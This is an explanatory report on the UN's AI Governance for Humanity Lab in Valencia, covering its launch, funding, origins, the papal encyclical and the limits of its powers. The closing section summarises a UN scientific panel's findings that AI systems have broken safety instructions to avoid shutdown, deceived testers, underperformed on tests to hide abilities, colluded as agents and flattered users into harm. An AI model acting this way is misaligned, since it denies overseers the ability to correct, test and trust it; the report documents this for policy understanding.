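# The UN's AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia

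## What the UN opened in Valencia on 28 May 2026

The AI Governance for Humanity Lab is a small United Nations policy unit in Quart de Poblet, a town next to Valencia, Spain. Its staff bring experts together and write analysis of AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. They do not build or test AI models. The Lab belongs to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), part of the UN Secretariat. ODET officially opened it on 28 May 2026 with the support of the Spanish government.

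The word "Lab" is slightly misleading. UN ODET's launch release, *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia* (2026), lists three areas of work: building a network across governments, industry, civil society and universities; comparing AI policies; and "prototyping new cooperative tools and practices". Only the prototyping sounds like laboratory work, and the tools seem to be procedures for governments rather than software. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a comment from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, mentions shared incident reporting and crisis protocols among the proposals in a report from the Lab.

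The UN International Computing Centre (UNICC), a separate body that supplies computing services to UN agencies, designs AI tools nearby at its own facility in Quart de Poblet. The tools serve purposes such as access to health services and emergency preparedness, according to Valencia Innovation Capital's *Artificial Inteligence*, a page on a local innovation site. A news item about "the UN's AI work in Valencia" could be about either the Lab or UNICC.

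### The launch

The opening took place in the conference centre of the UN's Information and Communications Technology Facility in Quart de Poblet. It combined a public event with the first Valencia Dialogues, the Lab's expert workshops, which ran over 28 and 29 May. The Spanish government expected about 60 "high-level" participants, according to La Moncloa's *Óscar López urges "action now"* (2026), published on the prime minister's website on the day of the launch. ODET gave no number. The four small-group workshops covered how different countries' AI rules can work together and how companies put such rules into practice. The Lab also plans meetings online and in other cities, according to *UN launches AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia*, a summary by the digital diplomacy site Digital Watch.

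Neither ODET nor the Spanish government named any of the workshop participants in its announcement. ODET described them only as AI governance experts, industry practitioners, researchers and policymakers. The two announcements don't show how many came from Africa, for example, or from American and Chinese AI companies, which matters quite a lot for a body that hopes to speak to all regions.

Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads ODET as an Under-Secretary-General and is also the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, spoke about practical cooperation. "AI Governance needs innovation. And it is here where the Valencia Lab stands," he said, according to UN ODET. He also thanked Spain and asked that governance keep pace with the technology, the local newspaper Diari Valencia reported in *United Nations launches AI Governance Lab in Quart de Poblet*.

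Óscar López, Spain's minister for digital transformation and the civil service, gave a more political speech. "AI must serve peace and it must serve people," he said, and he called on science and democracy to join forces so that AI would reduce poverty and the industrial gap between the Global North and the Global South. He invoked the Pope, whose encyclical on AI had come out three days earlier, and warned of "techno-fascism". He then listed Spain's own measures: its AI supervisory agency (AESIA), its Digital Rights Charter, and a bill on the good use and governance of AI that the cabinet had approved that week. He presented the Lab as further proof of the government's "political agenda". This is normal for a host country, but it is a reason to read Spain's account of the Lab with some care.

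The Lab has a much larger role in the Spanish account than in ODET's. In the Spanish version, it will act as "a global coordinating body to measure the impact of AI", and its reports will feed into decisions of the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. In ODET's release, the Lab builds shared understanding, works on making rules compatible and supports their implementation. The release does not mention measuring AI's impact. The Lab's first two papers were to go to an upcoming UN meeting as "analytical contributions", with a disclaimer that the views in them are those of the contributing experts and not necessarily the UN's.

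Diari Valencia followed the Spanish wording and listed evaluating AI's risks among the Lab's primary objectives. The mention of risk evaluation may be left over from an earlier plan. In 2025, Spain and ODET agreed on an "AI division" that would research standards, policies and "risk classification", according to *UN to open dedicated Valencia Artificial Intelligence division*, a notice from Spain's investment-promotion agency, Invest in Spain. Since the Lab is a unit of ODET, ODET's narrower description is the better guide to what it does.

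### Its head

Ana García Robles, a Spanish telecommunications engineer with an Executive MBA, runs the Lab. García Robles was previously secretary general of the Big Data Value Association, a public-private partnership that promotes the data economy and AI in the European Union, for nearly a decade. That career has centred on getting companies and public bodies to work together, and the official biography lists no post in diplomacy or at a regulator.

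The appointment became public on 15 April 2026, at an event that López's ministry organised under the title "AI at the Service of Humanity". According to the government's English account, La Moncloa's *Spanish national Ana García Robles to head the UN's AI Governance* (2026), García Robles asked "who decides the future of AI governance and with what tools", and warned that inclusion "may be formal, but not substantive" unless countries of the Global South take an active part in shaping the conversation. García Robles also promised the Lab's first results for July. The timetable was tight, because the official launch was still six weeks away and July began only five weeks after that.

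The news of the appointment came from Madrid. ODET did not name García Robles in its launch release, and Gill was the only UN official it quoted there.

### Names, site and starting date

The Lab appears under several names. "AI Governance for Humanity Lab" is the official UN name, and it echoes *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report whose recommendations the Lab is supposed to advance. Spanish government pages in English also use "AI Governance Lab for Humanity", and sometimes "Laboratory" instead of "Lab".

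The lab's English name varies because of translation. The Spanish name was "Laboratorio de Gobernanza de la IA para la Humanidad" both in April, in *La española Ana García Robles dirigirá el Laboratorio de Gobernanza* (2026), and in May, in *Óscar López anima a “actuar ahora”* (2026). Both came from López's ministry, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública. Spanish word order leaves open whether "for humanity" describes the governance or the laboratory, so a translator can choose either. The English versions on the prime minister's website are labelled "non official translation". An older name for the same unit, "AI for Humanity Lab", appears in La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez supports the UN's push for multilateral governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published that September.

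The Spanish government has described the lab's location in different ways. In April it said the headquarters would be in "the city of Valencia", but by the launch it was writing "Quart de Poblet (Valencia)", which is more exact because Quart de Poblet is a separate municipality. The 2025 agreement had planned to house the division at the Valencia premises of UNOPS, the UN agency that manages projects for other UN bodies. Neither ODET nor the Spanish government mentioned UNOPS in its launch release.

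The Spanish government says Valencia was chosen, "among other reasons", because of Spain's leading part in recent UN work on AI, and it also mentions its voluntary contribution of three million euros. A more practical reason is probably that the UN already had a building there. Its technology operations in the area go back to 2011, as a regional minister recalled in Diari Valencia's *Valencia, Technological Heart of the UN with New Digital Center*. The article reports on a new Digital Center that the UN Secretariat has opened on the same base. Staff at that centre look after the organisation's connectivity, cybersecurity, business applications and data platforms, with support from a UN site in Brindisi, Italy. This is not policy work, but the existing base meant that ODET could put a handful of policy staff on UN premises with a conference hall. García Robles met the head of the technology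 facility, Michel Bergeron, within a week of the appointment announcement, according to the ministry's *Coordination meeting with the head of the UN's AI Governance Laboratory* (2026).

The Spanish news site LaRepublica.es gave an earlier starting date, writing on 7 July 2026 in *Valencia alberga el Laboratorio de Gobernanza de la IA para la Humanidad* (2026) that the city had been the Lab's home "since March". Official notices from that spring suggest the Lab opened later. The Spanish government wrote on 15 April that the Lab "will be based" in Valencia, and on 21 April that it "will have" its headquarters there, with García Robles "recently appointed". UN ODET's list of announcements, *News and Resources*, has no entry about the Lab before 28 May.

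The LaRepublica.es article also dates the first global dialogue on AI governance to September 2025, when the UN held only a launch meeting. The first real session was under way in Geneva on the day the article appeared. Someone may well have been at work in March, since a paper due in July takes time to prepare, but the March date remains unconfirmed. The documented sequence is that Spain had announced Valencia as the seat by September 2025 and named the head in April 2026, and the Lab opened on 28 May.

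### The UN arrangements around the Lab

The Lab adds to a set of UN arrangements on AI that governments put in place between 2024 and 2026, and it is hard to understand without them.

The General Assembly decided on 24 December 2024 to create ODET, the lab's parent office. On 1 January 2025, ODET took over from the office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, which Gill had also led. *Global Cooperation on AI Governance*, ODET's overview of its AI work, lists four tasks, none of which gives it the power to make or enforce rules: advising the UN leadership on technology trends, arguing for digital cooperation, arranging policy discussions between governments and others, and coordinating the many UN agencies that deal with AI.

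UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation and AI, on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. Three days earlier, the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI had published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The body, made up of 39 experts from 33 countries, began work in October 2023 and made seven recommendations for filling gaps in global AI governance. Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory*, a reading guide to the field, describes *Governing AI for Humanity* as the blueprint and the Compact as the step that turned it into a mandate from governments. The Compact is a political commitment, not a treaty, so no court can enforce it against a state.

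Resolution 79/325, which the General Assembly adopted in August 2025, carried out part of that commitment by creating a scientific panel and a forum for discussion. Spain and Costa Rica co-facilitated the negotiations. The resolution also set themes for the forum. A consultation reply from the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), an alliance of civil-society groups, reproduces several of them, including safe and trustworthy AI, help for countries that lack AI capacity, human rights, and the "interoperability of governance approaches". Interoperability, the Lab's first subject, is the degree to which different countries' AI rules can work together. If rules were interoperable, a company could, for instance, use a safety report written for one regulator to satisfy another. ODET attributes only the panel and the forum to the resolution, and calls the Lab "a UN initiative anchored in" its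 own office.

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 12 February 2026 for three-year terms. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries, and assess the evidence on what AI can do and what harm or good it may cause. In March they elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel first met in person in Madrid in April, published a preliminary report on 1 July, and is due to publish a full one in 2027. It has since issued a shorter brief on AI agents and the loss of human control, which examines a break-in by OpenAI agents at the AI platform Hugging Face.

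At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments, together with companies, researchers and civil society, exchange experience and discuss cooperation. After the launch meeting in New York in September 2025, the first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants, 163 countries and over 60 ministers. It was about fifty times the size of the gathering in Quart de Poblet. The co-chairs publish a summary after each session. The Geneva summary emphasised the gap between countries that have AI capacity and those that lack it, human rights and the protection of children, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The second session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

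On paper, the Lab is to serve these arrangements as follows:

- For ODET, it carries out part of the office's task of arranging policy discussions, with expert workshops like those of May.
- For the Compact, it is to help governments, companies, scientists and civil society act on the AI commitments, and to study how industry applies them.
- For the Global Dialogue, it supplies papers, beginning with one on the patchwork of national AI rules and one on company practice. The Spanish government adds that it should bring in views from the regions that global talks are supposed to reflect.
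- For the Scientific Panel, the role is vague. ODET writes only that the Lab "supports the architecture" to which the Panel belongs, and La Moncloa that its reports will support "international scientific panels". Neither describes a procedure by which a paper from Valencia would reach the Panel's 40 members.

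## How the Lab came about and what the Pope's encyclical had to do with it

The Lab grew out of a report that a UN expert group published in September 2024 and a grant that the Spanish cabinet approved in May 2025. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI came out three days before the Lab opened, too late to affect the Lab's funding, location, name or purpose. The encyclical did influence the Spanish minister's speech at the launch, and it may have come up in the workshops.

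### The report behind the Lab

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) argued that the world had many documents on AI governance, but none that was both global in reach and comprehensive. Many countries had no say in the existing initiatives. The initiatives also did not fit together, which risked splitting the world into "disconnected and incompatible" regimes, and too few commitments had any practical effect. The Lab's two subjects, making rules compatible and getting them applied, come almost directly from these criticisms.

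The report's best-known figure concerns the countries without a say. The Advisory Body took seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN and counted which of the 193 UN member states were party to each. The sample consisted of:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
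- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration, from the second (2024)

Seven countries were party to all seven: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 14 were party to four to six, and 54 to one to three. The remaining 118, which were party to none, were mostly in three of the UN's regional groups: 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Only one of the 23 Eastern European states was party to none, and all 29 in the group of Western European and other states were party to at least one.

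The seven countries in this count are the members of the G7. Because the sample includes a statement by G7 ministers, no other country could have had a full score, so the figure of seven is less informative than it looks. The figure of 118 is more useful, but it also depends on the sample. The Advisory Body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024, and almost every country took part in those. It also did not count a country as involved merely because the European Union or the African Union was.

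These choices are defensible if the aim is to show which countries took part when smaller groups of states wrote their own principles, but they don't show that 118 countries had never agreed to anything on AI. The count also leaves out national law, so a country could be party to none of the seven and still have its own AI rules. The Lab compares how countries govern AI, so those national rules matter to its work at least as much as signatures on declarations.

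The Advisory Body made seven recommendations:

1. A scientific panel on AI, with an annual report on capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties.
2. A policy dialogue between governments and others, twice a year.
3. An "AI standards exchange", which would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems.
4. A network of centres that offer training, computing power and data to countries short of them.
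5. A global fund for AI, to pay for such access where countries cannot.
6. A framework for the data on which developers train AI, covering its origin, use and exchange.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat, to act as the "glue" between the other six.

None of these is a policy lab. ODET writes that the Lab "advances the recommendations" of the report without singling any out, so the connection has to be inferred from the wording. The policy dialogue is the closest match. One of its purposes was to promote common understandings of how private and public bodies implement AI governance measures, "to enhance international interoperability of AI governance", which is very nearly the Lab's programme. Another was to let states voluntarily share AI incidents that had overwhelmed their agencies, and Chatham House found shared incident reporting among the proposals in the Lab's own report.

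The AI office is the other recommendation with a clear link to the Lab. The Advisory Body wanted the office to support the panel and the dialogue and to reach out to companies, civil society and universities. ODET now does much of this, partly through the Lab. The Lab could also help with the standards exchange, since comparing two countries' rules on "high-risk" AI requires knowing what each means by the term. Its papers might be useful in training officials. It has no visible connection with the global fund or the data framework, the recommendations that would have cost the most or raised the hardest commercial questions.

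The Lab's modest powers also go back to this report. The Advisory Body proposed a "light, agile" structure, and the Lab is part of that plan. The Advisory Body wrote that AI governance might later need more authority, including monitoring, verification and enforcement, but left those powers for a time when the risks had become more acute. Its proposals drew on more than 250 written submissions and 18 specialist discussions involving over 500 experts. It described the result as a majority consensus that did not commit any member to every point.

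### Spain's money and diplomacy

Spain was involved in this process before it paid for anything. Carme Artigas, Spain's former secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, co-chaired the Advisory Body. The government dates its commitment to a speech Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez gave to the General Assembly in 2023.

On 6 May 2025, Spain's cabinet approved a voluntary contribution of €3 million to ODET. The Ministry for Digital Transformation said in *The Government establishes in the Valencian Community a United Nations division* (2025) that ODET would use the money to set up a division in Valencia. The ministry named three tasks for the division: researching AI standards and policies, classifying risks, and, for two years, supporting the secretariat of the initiatives that follow from the Global Digital Compact. The Lab's comparison of national rules continues the first task.

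The ministry said that in return Spain hoped to move "the Spanish model of artificial intelligence to the center of international negotiations". It also presented the new office as part of the region's recovery from the DANA, the storm that flooded the area around Valencia in October 2024 and killed more than 200 people. The ministry argued that a UN office would help the local economy by attracting other organisations.

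Regional recovery is a good reason to put an office in Valencia, and it probably explains the choice of city better than anything in the report on AI governance. Spain's stated hope of promoting its own model is more awkward, because Spain applies the EU's AI Act, one of the main sets of rules that the Lab has to compare with others. A government in Asia or Africa might reasonably ask whether a unit funded by Spain will treat the European approach as one option among several or as the standard. Nothing published about the Lab so far shows such a bias.

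It is unclear how much of the €3 million is for the Lab. In May 2025 the ministry said the contribution would establish the division and support wider UN work on AI. A year later, in its account of the launch, La Moncloa wrote that Spain had pledged the same sum "to support these initiatives", meaning the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Neither gave a breakdown, so the figure is best read as the most the Lab can have received from this grant, not as its budget. If the two years of secretariat support run from the cabinet's decision, they end in May 2027.

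According to Spanish government sources, the contribution is the largest any country has made to the UN for AI governance. That may well be true, since voluntary payments for this purpose have been few. ODET's launch release acknowledges "the support of the Kingdom of Spain" but gives no sum.

While the cabinet was approving the money, Spanish diplomats were helping to negotiate the details of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The UN ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, Héctor Gómez and Maritza Chan Valverde, led the consultations as co-facilitators. Co-facilitators listen to the member states, draft a text and revise it until enough of them can accept it. The General Assembly adopted the resulting text as resolution 79/325 more than three months after Spain approved its contribution.

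Spain was acting as a neutral broker on the panel and the dialogue, and had also promised money for the work around them. At the UN, the countries that care most about a subject often do both. Doing both gave Spain a strong claim to host whatever came next.

ODET and Spain then formalised the contribution. Gill said the money would "help advance the recommendations" of the Advisory Body's report, according to Invest in Spain. ODET used nearly the same words to describe the Lab at its launch a year later. During the same visit, well before the Lab had a head or an opening date, Gill attended a meeting of an 11-member international council that advises the Spanish government on AI, and met Spanish companies, academics and civil-society groups.

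Sánchez made the plan public on 25 September 2025, at the UN event in New York that launched the Global Dialogue. Valencia, he announced, would host an "AI for Humanity Lab", which La Moncloa described as a hub for innovation and multilateral cooperation. He also offered to host the first meeting of the Scientific Panel, which took place in Madrid the following April. He said AI was "unstoppable but cannot be ungovernable" and recalled that the UN had promoted the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 to put nuclear power to peaceful use. The comparison somewhat overstates the Lab's powers, because the Lab has no inspectors like those the atomic agency sends into nuclear plants.

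The Spanish account of that speech also calls resolution 79/325 the first consensus resolution on global AI governance. That is a stretch, because the General Assembly had already adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote in 2024, one on safe and trustworthy systems and one on helping countries build AI capacity. Resolution 79/325, which Spain and Costa Rica steered, was new in a narrower and more important way, because it created permanent bodies.

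### What the encyclical asks of public authorities

An encyclical is a formal letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching. *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is Leo XIV's encyclical "on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May 2026 and presented it at the Vatican on 25 May. The signing came exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum novarum*, the letter on industrial workers that founded modern Catholic social teaching. AI governance is one of many subjects in the encyclical's roughly 230 paragraphs, alongside work, education, truth in public life and war.

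The claim that AI is not morally neutral appears early, in a passage on technology in general. In paragraph 9, Leo grants that technology in the abstract is neither the solution to humanity's problems nor an evil in itself. But he holds that in practice it is not neutral, because it takes on the character of the people who design, finance, regulate and use it. Since he includes regulators, his view implies that a government that makes rules for AI, or declines to, shares responsibility for what the technology becomes.

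Paragraph 5 applies this to power. Leo writes that states used to drive innovation, but that the main actors today are private companies, often transnational and with more resources than many governments. Their power is harder to see and govern. He concludes that societies need adequate legal instruments to protect justice and limit the damage, but that regulation alone is not enough, because one must also ask who holds the power and what they want it for.

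Elsewhere in the letter, the Pope writes more bluntly that a more moral AI will not suffice if only a handful of people decide what counts as moral, a passage quoted in the Associated Press report *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI* (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026). In the same passage, he asks for "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users" and politicians who do not abdicate their responsibility. He is demanding binding law and supervisors who do not depend on the companies. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the Vatican presentation and welcomed outside criticism of this kind.

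Leo uses two biblical stories to explain how he thinks people should govern AI together. In paragraph 7 he describes the builders of the tower of Babel, who had one language, one technology and one direction, and ended up scattered. He contrasts them in paragraph 8 with Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem after the exile by giving each family its own stretch and coordinating the work, rather than imposing a solution from above. In paragraph 13 Leo divides today's work among researchers, business people, workers, teachers, legislators, civil society and religious communities. He turns to practical measures in paragraph 14, such as assessing AI's human and social impact, promoting digital literacy and including the most vulnerable people.

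This resembles the Lab's work on interoperability, which also means letting each country keep its own rules and making them fit together, rather than writing one law for the world. But the Church and the UN could easily have arrived at the idea independently. Catholic teaching has long preferred coordination to uniformity, a principle it calls subsidiarity, and the UN has its own reasons, chiefly that its members would not agree to a single law.

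The word "disarmed" made the headlines. Leo explained it in his address on 25 May, published as the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He said that to disarm AI is to free it "from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". The term covers weapons, but also algorithms that use prejudiced data to keep people from healthcare or work. He compared AI with nuclear energy, which he said must serve everyone, and argued that any great technical power needs moral judgement and "public control". He did not call for an end to AI, and said that disarming it "is not enough. We must build."

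The encyclical is much more specific about weapons. According to Winfield and colleagues, Leo declares it "not permissible" to leave lethal, irreversible decisions to AI systems, and he asks for enough transparency to always identify who in the chain of command ordered an AI-assisted strike.

Two sections of the last chapter concern international bodies, one on the crisis of multilateralism and the other on the need for diplomacy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, read the letter as a defence of multilateral cooperation and found that it "closely echoes established principles of international law". That fits Leo's account of his role. In paragraph 18 he distinguishes the Church from the political community and respects the autonomy of worldly affairs, and in his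 address he said that the Church has no technical answers. He gives governments criteria for judging AI and leaves the design of institutions to them.

### Did the encyclical inspire the Lab?

The two histories look like this side by side:

| Date | The Lab | The Vatican |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2024 | The Advisory Body publishes its report | |
| 6 May 2025 | Spain's cabinet approves €3 million | The papacy is vacant |
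| 8 May 2025 | | Cardinals elect Leo XIV |
| 25 September 2025 | Sánchez names Valencia as the seat | |
| 15 April 2026 | Spain announces the Lab's head | |
| 15 May 2026 | | Leo signs the encyclical |
| 25 May 2026 | | Leo presents the encyclical |
| 28 May 2026 | ODET opens the Lab | |

Spain's cabinet approved the money when there was no pope. Francis had died in April 2025, and the conclave did not begin until 7 May. Within days of his election, Leo named AI as the biggest challenge facing humanity, but the cabinet had already made its decision. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública was using the Lab's name in April 2026, before Leo signed the encyclical. "Humanity" in the name comes from the title of the 2024 report, and its likeness to "Humanitas" is a coincidence.

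There is also no sign that the encyclical determined even the date the Lab opened. The UN calendar explains that date well enough. The Lab's first papers were due at the Global Dialogue in early July, so the workshops behind them could hardly have taken place much later than the end of May.

ODET's own account of the Lab's origins supports the same conclusion. In its launch release, ODET credits the Advisory Body's report and the Spanish government and does not mention the Pope. Gill did not mention him either in the remarks that ODET and the local press published. These omissions would be weak evidence on their own, because an organisation that speaks for 193 states of many religions and none might hesitate to credit a pope even if he had influenced it. They are stronger evidence because Gill had already given the same explanation in 2025, before there was an encyclical.

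The only remaining link to the Pope is a sentence in Óscar López's launch speech, in which he said that the Pope and ordinary people wanted "hope and solutions" from the UN, governments and experts. The Spanish original, in the press notice of the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, has the same meaning. López presented the Lab as the sort of thing the Pope was asking for, but he did not say that the Pope had asked for the Lab itself or that it was created in response.

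López also had domestic reasons to bring up the Pope, who was a convenient ally for a minister in a left-wing government who was promoting AI regulation. Leo was about to visit Spain, where the encyclical had received an unusually broad welcome. On 1 June the heads of the main employers' federation and of a large trade union joined the president of the bishops' conference in Madrid to discuss it, according to the Fundación Pablo VI's *Iglesia, sindicatos, empresarios y tecnología se unen para desarmar la IA*.

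No press report seems to state outright that the encyclical inspired the Lab, and Diari Valencia covered the launch without mentioning the Pope. The idea that it did most likely arose from the three-day gap and López's remark, which are easy to conflate in a short summary. By the same reasoning, one could credit the encyclical with Spain's AI governance bill, which the cabinet approved that week, though it must have been in preparation for months.

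The Lab's programme also looks unlike that of a body inspired by the encyclical. Leo writes most strongly about war and gives much attention to jobs and the dignity of work, but the Lab's first workshops covered neither subject. The Advisory Body had advised that the UN's AI office should focus on civilian uses, so military AI, on which Leo was most specific, was marginal to the plan from the beginning. Leo also wants binding law and independent oversight, while the Lab offers analysis that governments may use or ignore.

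There is a better case for a common background. Carme Artigas, who co-chaired the Advisory Body, had also taken part in expert groups on AI at the Vatican, according to the Fundación Pablo VI, and she was on the panel in Madrid on 1 June. The Holy See, the Church's central government, takes part in UN debates. Its delegation had raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September 2025, and the encyclical expands on them, as the Social Science Research Council noted in *Magnifica Humanitas*. Ideas could have passed in either direction through these contacts. The comparison with nuclear technology, for example, appears in the Advisory Body's report in 2024, Sánchez's speech in 2025 and the Pope's address in 2026. It is difficult to establish more than this because Vatican officials have declined to say who contributed to the encyclical.

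The Vatican's work on AI before Leo became pope might have influenced the people who planned the Lab. Church officials had been talking to technology companies for a decade, and Francis spoke about AI more and more towards the end of his life. But this would be a claim about the Church's general influence on the AI debate, and it would need its own evidence.

The encyclical came too late to affect the decision to create the Lab, the grant, the choice of Valencia or the appointment of García Robles. It almost certainly came too late to affect the choice of workshop topics, because ODET had to invite experts and plan two papers in advance. It could have affected what people said in the workshops on 28 and 29 May, the drafting of the papers in June, and anything the Lab has done since. A citation in one of the Lab's papers or an invitation to the Holy See would be reasonable evidence that it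 did. López's speech is the only documented case of its influence so far, and it concerns how a politician presented the Lab rather than what the Lab does.

The encyclical has had clearer effects elsewhere. From 14 to 16 July 2026 the Vatican held a summit on AI and nuclear disarmament at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome. *Pope's encyclical sparks Vatican summit on AI, nuclear disarmament* (Adibuah, 2026) traced the summit directly to the encyclical. According to the National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV Tells UN* (2026), Leo also drew on it in a message of 8 July to AI for Good, a yearly summit in Geneva run by the UN's telecommunications agency. The Global Dialogue, for which the Lab had written its first papers, had closed in the same city the day before.

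## What the Lab is authorised and equipped to do

The Lab can organise expert meetings, compare countries' AI rules and publish analysis. It has no power to inspect or penalise AI companies, and its known staff and funding are far too small to test AI models. Some descriptions suggest otherwise, mostly because they use the phrase "risk assessment" without saying who would assess what.

### The UN's description and Spain's

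UN ODET and La Moncloa both described the Lab's job on the day it opened:

| Task | UN ODET | La Moncloa |
|---|---|---|
| Shared understanding of how countries govern AI | Yes | Yes, in almost the same words |
| Making rules work together | Yes | Yes |
| Supporting implementation across regions and sectors | Yes | Yes |
| Building networks | Across governments, industry, civil society and universities | A "community" around the Valencia Dialogues |
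| Prototyping tools for cooperation | Yes | No mention |
| Coordination | Supports the UN's "architecture for global cooperation" | "Global coordinating body" |
| Measuring AI's impact | No mention | Yes |
| Risk assessment | No mention | Yes |
| Use of the Lab's reports | Contributions to the Global Dialogue | Input to General Assembly decisions |

The top three rows match so closely that the Spanish government seems to have taken ODET's description and added to it. The additions make the Lab sound like an authority.

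Three job advertisements show what work the UN was prepared to pay for. The United Nations' *Programme Management Officer (Head of the AI Governance for Humanity Lab)* (2025), the vacancy notice for the head, lists the Lab's objectives as building networks, encouraging new norms of information-sharing within them, and supporting international cooperation on AI. The head organises meetings, does research, drafts papers and manages the team. UNOPS's *Programme Manager* (2025) advertises for a research lead, and its *Programme Management* (2025) advertises for a research officer who compares national rules. None of the three notices lists measuring AI's impact or assessing its risks as a duty.

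Even so, risk assessment became prominent in the coverage. Digital Watch's *Spain urges immediate action on global AI governance at UN laboratory launch* repeated the Spanish list of tasks and, in its own comment, listed risk assessment first among the Lab's areas of focus. The "risk classification" that Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation announced in May 2025 is narrower than risk assessment. It usually means sorting uses of AI into legal categories, which is close to what the Lab does.

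### Three activities that people call risk assessment

Take software that ranks job applicants. Someone could assess its risks in at least three ways, and each needs different people.

**Testing a model** means running it and observing what it does. Testers could submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name and check whether the scores differ. They give the most capable general-purpose models harder tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network. Testing requires access to the model, computing power and engineers. AI companies do most of the testing, on their own models. Some governments also have testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

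**Reviewing the evidence** means collecting other people's tests, studies and incident reports and judging what they show as a whole. For example, a reviewer would ask whether the bias that testers found in a few hiring products is common, and whether it changes who gets the job. At the UN, the Scientific Panel does this work. UNRIC's *AI explained*, a guide from the UN's information centre for western Europe, describes the Panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is a separate review of the same kind, and the UK institute provides its secretariat. Yoshua Bengio chaired that report and also co-chairs the Panel.

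**Comparing how laws classify risk** means reading legal texts. The EU's AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk and attaches duties to it, while another country may have no such category and rely on its discrimination law. A company can learn from a comparison that its obligations differ between the two places, but not whether its software is biased. The differences are a practical problem. At a session of the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy, Yik Chan Chin called for harmonising risk categories across jurisdictions, according to Digital Watch's *WS #97 Interoperability of AI Governance*.

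Of testing models, reviewing evidence and comparing laws, only comparing laws fits the Lab's documented tasks. It depends on the other two, because a legal category makes sense only if the systems in it really are more dangerous. Establishing that requires a review of the evidence, which in turn requires tests, so the Lab works two steps away from the models themselves.

### The Scientific Panel's preliminary report

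The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published on 1 July 2026, is the UN's main review of the evidence. The Panel synthesises existing research and does not run tests. Its report represents a "broad consensus" among the 40 members, none of whom had to endorse every point. Even a loose consensus has some value because the members include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian.

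The Panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The report mostly stays within that limit, though it suggests that national AI safety institutes and a global fund for AI may help. According to a disclaimer, the report does not represent the views of the United Nations. News coverage tended to attribute the report's views to the UN anyway, as in the headline of Stanciuc (2026), *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules*.

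The Panel found that AI is already causing some harms. Sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material are circulating more widely, and mostly hurt women and children. Criminals have used AI in cyberattacks. Chatbots that agree with whatever a user believes have played a part in several severe mental-health incidents, including deaths. The Panel also warned that inexpensive, targeted persuasion is weakening the agreement on facts that democratic debate needs.

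The Panel's warnings about the future are more serious. More capable systems could let people with little skill commit fraud, attack computer systems or misuse biotechnology. The Panel also found that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. There are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, will follow instructions, and there is growing evidence of cases where they don't. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel concluded that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

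A large part of the report explains why testing has fallen behind:

- Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, and they largely design the safety tests themselves. Government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share.
- A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training.
- Leading models get nearly full marks on more and more tests, which then can't distinguish a very good model from a better one.
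- Models sometimes deceive the people who test them.
- Some models may recognise a test and hide a dangerous ability by underperforming.
- Agents carry out long tasks with many tools, and methods for testing this are immature. Several agents together may also collude or come into conflict.

The speed of AI progress makes all of this harder. According to the Panel's report, the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

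The Panel described three partial remedies. Testers can replace fixed questions with tasks in a live environment, but these cost more to build. Researchers can look inside a model for signs of dishonesty, but outsiders can do this only if the company gives them deeper access. Governments and companies can also use incident reports to track what happens after release. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already keep incident databases, and EU law will require reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems.

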